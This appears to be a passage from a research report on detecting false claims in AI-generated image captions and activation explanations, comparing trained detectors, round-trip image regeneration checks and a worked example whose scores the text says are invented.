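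Real errors were also much harder to detect than artificial ones. GPT-5-mini scored 92 to 95 on two older benchmarks with artificially altered captions, but 70 to 82 on mistakes four captioners had made. Real mistakes may be harder to detect partly because they sound right. When Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, a language model assigned higher probability to the false sentences than to the true ones.

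The best of four models found only about 24% of the false passages when told that a sentence was false and asked which words were wrong. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* that training on the task helps a great deal. They trained small vision-language models on 4,884 drone-photograph captions in which people had marked the false words. The scores combine precision and recall.

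| Detector | Score (0–100) | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no errors" | 43.0 | – |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 49.8 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 70.0 | 5.19 |
| InternVL3-1B, trained | 76.9 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained | 79.3 | 0.30 |

The best detector found the false word in 84% of captions that had only one, but found all the false words in only 40% of captions that had several. A second model then used the image and the suspected words to rewrite the captions, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 48% to 20%. These detectors were trained on one collection of aerial photographs, so their scores may differ on other images.

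A detector can also score well without using the image. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested methods that use the captioner's attention patterns and internal states to look for errors. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, and a rule that used only a word's position relative to the caption's length averaged 80.5 on the 0–100 scale. The best of seven methods averaged 81.3. Two methods based on attention kept most of their accuracy when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. When the researchers asked one captioner to describe the smallest objects first, so that errors came earlier, both methods fell nearly to chance.

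None of these studies tests a round-trip check, and there still seems to be no head-to-head comparison with direct detectors on the same human-labelled captions. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists a round-trip design alongside direct detectors but does not compare their performance. The closest evidence is CAMScore's small advantage over CLIPScore on whole captions. Because the image-text matching models did poorly on HalDec-Bench, that advantage is little evidence that a round-trip check would outperform a modern detector. The indirect evidence favours checking claims directly against the image, which takes less compute, handles one claim at a time, and does not depend on a generator's ability to draw.

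Adding a round trip to other detectors may help because it may make different mistakes. Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of two detectors, Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini, and beat the stronger one on seven of eight captioners, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that adding weak methods improved a combination of stronger ones. A round trip might add more than another judge would, since judges are bad at finding their own errors, but nobody appears to have measured this.

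### Claims with nothing to look at

A person or a model can check a claim by direct inspection if they can examine its subject, such as a photograph, document, table or program. This also works for part of an activation explanation, because anyone with the text can check whether the text mentions King Jungjong. It does not work for claims like "the model is deciding to soften bad news". Lek and colleagues' judge excluded such claims from its count of unsupported claims, so Flow-NLA's improvement on that count does not cover them.

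A claim about internal processing can still imply something observable. Bazzani and Mossing built a test of this kind with multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last one. If Qwen3-8B chooses that wrong option, the researchers remove the square and ask again. If the model switches to the correct answer, the square misled it, and if it gives the same wrong answer, it would have erred anyway. A judge then has to determine which case occurred using only the NLA's explanation.

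This test takes its ground truth from the model's behaviour rather than from a reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing found that none of their improvements to the NLA raised the score, and neither did training beyond the first 100 rounds. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, a better check could reject claims about that behaviour but could not produce correct ones.

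### A worked procedure for one caption

A caption can illustrate the whole check because every stage is available. Suppose the photograph shows a dog with a green collar on a grey sofa, and the caption reads, "A dog with a green collar lies on a sofa beside a red ball, waiting for a walk." The scores below are invented.

The caption should be split into claims that can each be false by themselves: the animal is a dog, its collar is green, it is on a sofa, a red ball is beside it, and it is waiting for a walk.

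**Each claim needs a rival description** that changes only that claim and sounds as natural as the original. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang and colleagues had one model insert errors into captions and another look for them without seeing the image, then discarded every error the second model could find. The same filter suits rivals, because even an unsupported claim could score better than an absurd alternative. A claim that something is present should also be compared with a version of the description that omits it. If the photograph contains neither a ball nor a cushion, replacing "ball" with "cushion" only compares two false claims.

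The model that regenerates the pictures should not have been trained with the captioner, and it should not draw balls beside dogs unprompted. Generating 16 pictures per version, using the same 16 seeds for each, gives 16 margins per rival.

With a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error of the average margin is 0.01. An average margin above 0.02 supports the claim, one below −0.02 counts against it, and anything in between leaves it undecided.

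| Claim | Alternative | Average margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal is a dog | A cat | +0.120 | Supported |
| It is on a sofa | On a rug | +0.085 | Supported |
| Its collar is green | A blue collar | +0.006 | Undecided |
| A red ball is beside it | A blue cushion | +0.004 | Undecided |
| A red ball is beside it | Claim deleted | −0.031 | Counts against the claim |
| It is waiting for a walk | Waiting for dinner | −0.003 | Undecided |

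The claim about the collar is true, but the collar is too small to change the score. The ball's effect is visible only in comparison with the version without it. With 16 pairs and this threshold, about 5% of claims that have no effect on the picture will still get a verdict by chance.

An easy control, based on the blank-image idea, is to compare the same generated pictures with an unrelated photograph, such as one of a street. If the version without the ball still scores 0.03 higher, the comparator is favoring emptier pictures, and the margin is not evidence about the dog's photograph.

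A vision-language model from a third developer checks each remaining undecided claim directly against the photograph. It also rechecks the ball, since deleting a true claim can raise the score if the generator draws the object badly. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses three verdicts that fit this step: verified, false and ambiguous. The model marks the collar as verified, the ball as false and the walk as ambiguous, because the photograph is not enough to decide whether the walk claim is true.

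The procedure needs 112 pictures for one sentence, which would take about a minute and a half at the speed Kim and colleagues reported for ESREAL. Five direct questions would take far less time, so for everyday captions it makes sense to ask them first and generate pictures only for claims on which two judges disagree, or for captions that the judge may have written itself. An editor can then delete the claim about the ball and keep the one about the collar. The editor should also delete the claim about the walk or qualify it with "perhaps", since neither the pictures nor the judge supported it.
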